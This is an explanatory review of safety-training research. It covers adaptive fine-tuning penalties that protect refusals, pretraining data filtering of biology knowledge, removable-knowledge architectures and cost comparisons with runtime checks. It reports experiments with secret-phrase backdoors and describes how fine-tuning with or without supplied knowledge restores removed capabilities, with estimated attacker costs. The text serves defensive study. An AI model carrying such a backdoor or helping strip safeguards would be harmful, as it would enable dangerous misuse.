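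### Protecting refusals during honest fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune a model don't want to weaken its safeguards. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, offer them a training method that becomes stricter when the data looks risky. For each batch of examples, it minimises

loss = (1 − β) × error on the new data + β × distance from the original model

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × s

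The distance is the KL divergence, as in preference training, and s estimates the batch's risk on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate comes from either a probe that reads the model's internal activity before it answers or a second language model that judges the answers. Suppose β can range from 0.1 to 0.9. A harmless batch with a risk of 0.05 gives a β of 0.14, so the model mostly learns the new task. A batch with a risk of 0.95 gives a β of 0.86, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

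The researchers fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples. In a separate test, they trained the models to comply with harmful requests only when a secret phrase appeared. The table shows how often each model then gave harmful answers, with the secret phrase present in the second test.

| Model | Harmful examples: no penalty / fixed / adaptive | Secret phrase: no penalty / fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|
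| Phi-3.5-mini | 97.3% / 5.3% / 1.7% | 10.0% / 9.3% / 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% / 4.3% / 3.7% | 91.7% / 21.0% / 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.3% / 6.7% / 6.7% | 94.7% / 42.3% / 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.9% / 13.7% / 5.7% | 93.3% / 46.0% / 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96.9% / 14.0% / 9.1% | 90.3% / 44.3% / 18.0% |

In the first test, a fixed penalty gave most of the protection. Adapting the penalty to each batch helped much more in the secret-phrase test, where the training data mixed harmful answers with refusals. The method also preserves the original model's faults. When prompts lacked the secret phrase, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 12.3% of the time after adaptive training and 3.3% after training with no penalty, because the penalty also kept it from learning the refusals in the data.

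The finished model needs no extra computation to answer requests, but the method works only if whoever fine-tunes the model chooses to use it. It suits honest developers, and companies that let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. An attacker with a copy of the weights can leave the penalty out.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal training is fragile partly because the dangerous knowledge is still there. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop models from learning it in the first place. They used biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless to study, and filtered it out of the training data with a cascade:

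1. A large language model read a collection of scientific papers on the unwanted subjects and listed their technical terms.
2. Software searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents in the main training phase contained fewer than two of them and stayed in.
3. A small classifier read the remaining 8% and removed documents that seemed to contain the unwanted knowledge.

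A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had flagged. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, using 550 billion tokens for each filtered model and for the unfiltered one.

A model can score 46% on the standard test of this kind of biology by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also ran a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side. In the table, "mixed filter" refers to using only the word search for the main training phase and both filtering stages for a shorter final phase.

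| Test | No filter | Word search only | Mixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Unwanted biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing, and the mixed filter had almost no effect on general knowledge. But even the unfiltered model scored only about 11 percentage points above chance. A filter for a frontier model would have to suppress much more knowledge, including knowledge the model might work out from permitted material.

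To test how well the filtered models resisted tampering, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens of the unwanted biology, in about 10,000 steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, an alternative defence that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

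Running both stages on all the data added 0.83% to the arithmetic operations used in training. About two thirds of that went on preparing examples for the classifier, work that need not grow with the size of the main model. The overhead is this low only for developers who filter before training starts. A developer who wants to remove knowledge from a finished model by filtering has to retrain it from the beginning.

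### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the summary. This matters for agents that can search the web, although anyone who can find the right paper that way could also read it themselves.

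Circuit Breaking helped because it made models worse at using such information even when it was in the prompt. Combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

A company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness to its advantage by training a model without the dangerous knowledge and letting verified users connect it to a restricted database. A thief who took only the weights would not get the database.

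### The price of putting it back

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that fine-tuning O'Brien and colleagues' model for 10,000 steps would cost about $50 in computing time. The original filtering run used 80 GPUs for a day and a half, which comes to about $11,500 at $4 per GPU-hour. For a model 100 times as large, the same amount of fine-tuning might cost an attacker $5,000, which a well-funded group could still afford.

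O'Brien and colleagues reply that the main obstacle is finding the right data. The papers and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models that analyse proteins, leaving out proteins from viruses, and then fine-tuned them on the missing proteins, most of which are in public databases. This restored nearly all the lost ability. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, it cost between $47 and $79. Filtering therefore seems to work as a safeguard only while the missing data is hard to find.

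Larger models may be harder to restore. In the protein experiments, both the cost of recovery and the share of the original training data it required rose with model size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) had found that this share fell with size in language models, so it is unclear how the cost will grow for frontier systems.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering works better at larger scales, especially when it removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical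 questions, which eases the concern that a model has to understand a subject to refuse to discuss it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering can build lasting safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. Cybersecurity is particularly hard to filter because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

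Other researchers are trying to make dangerous knowledge removable. During training, the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) directs this knowledge into a designated set of weights that the developer can then delete. This gave a better balance between removing dangerous knowledge and keeping the rest than data filtering did, but it made training less efficient. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to finished mixture-of-experts models by moving the knowledge into experts that the developer can cut out. Some of the knowledge stayed in the rest of the network until a further cleanup step. *DETER* (2026) instead tries to suppress a subject during the initial training, so that an attacker needs more fine-tuning to teach it to the model later.

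Since none of these safeguards is certain to last, the decision to publish also matters. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own model before release, including by fine-tuning it for harmful uses, and judge it by the most dangerous version they can produce. They also recommend releasing in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, giving it first to vetted security partners and publishing the weights only after completing its safety tests.

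### When training pays for itself

An operator that keeps control of its model can choose between training and runtime measures, and the cheaper option depends on how many requests it serves. Training costs money once, while a runtime measure costs a little every time. If both protect equally well, then

break-even number of requests = cost of training ÷ runtime overhead per request

If training costs $200,000 and a runtime check adds $0.0002 to each request, the two cost the same after a billion requests, which a service with 10 million requests a day would reach in 100 days. If an average request costs $0.02 to answer, the check's overhead is 1%, about what Anthropic estimates for its latest classifiers. Drawing 20 answers instead of one would add $0.38 per request, and training would be cheaper after about 526,000 requests, which the same service would reach in less than 80 minutes.

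This simple version leaves out the cost of testing, of wrongful refusals, and of training any classifier that the runtime measure needs. A fuller formula compares all the one-off costs with all the costs per request:

break-even number = (one-off cost of training − one-off cost of runtime measure) ÷ (runtime cost per request − training's side effects per request)

The figures in this example are invented. Each wrongful refusal costs $0.10. The first option wrongly refuses 0.1% of requests, and the second wrongly refuses 0.05%.

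| Cost | Training the main model | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Testing | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Compute per request | $0 | $0.0002 |
| Wrongful refusals, per request | $0.0001 | $0.00005 |

Training costs $200,000 more up front than the runtime check but $0.00015 less per request, so it breaks even after about 1.33 billion requests. If training made the model wrongly refuse 0.25% of requests, those refusals would cost as much as running the check, and training would never break even.

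Delay can matter more than any of these costs. If the check makes each user wait a tenth of a second, and that time is valued at the average US wage, the delay costs about $0.0009 per request, more than four times the compute cost. Including it would lower the break-even point to about 185 million requests. Running the check in parallel could avoid most of this cost.

Testing is also hard to treat as a one-time cost. Tse and colleagues advise developers to retest the affected parts of a model after any significant change to its data, training methods, design or tools. Training pays off only while the company keeps using that model. If the company replaces the model every six months and has to repeat the work each time, the training in this example needs about 7.4 million requests a day to break even.

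The calculation assumes equal protection, which is often unrealistic. Safe-RLHF, a fine-tuning method, achieved a better balance than LARA and, once trained, used less compute per request. In other cases an operator may need both training and extra runtime compute, since longer reasoning protected image models much better when they had been adversarially trained.

No amount of spending on runtime checks protects the copies of published weights that other people run, so there is no break-even point to calculate.
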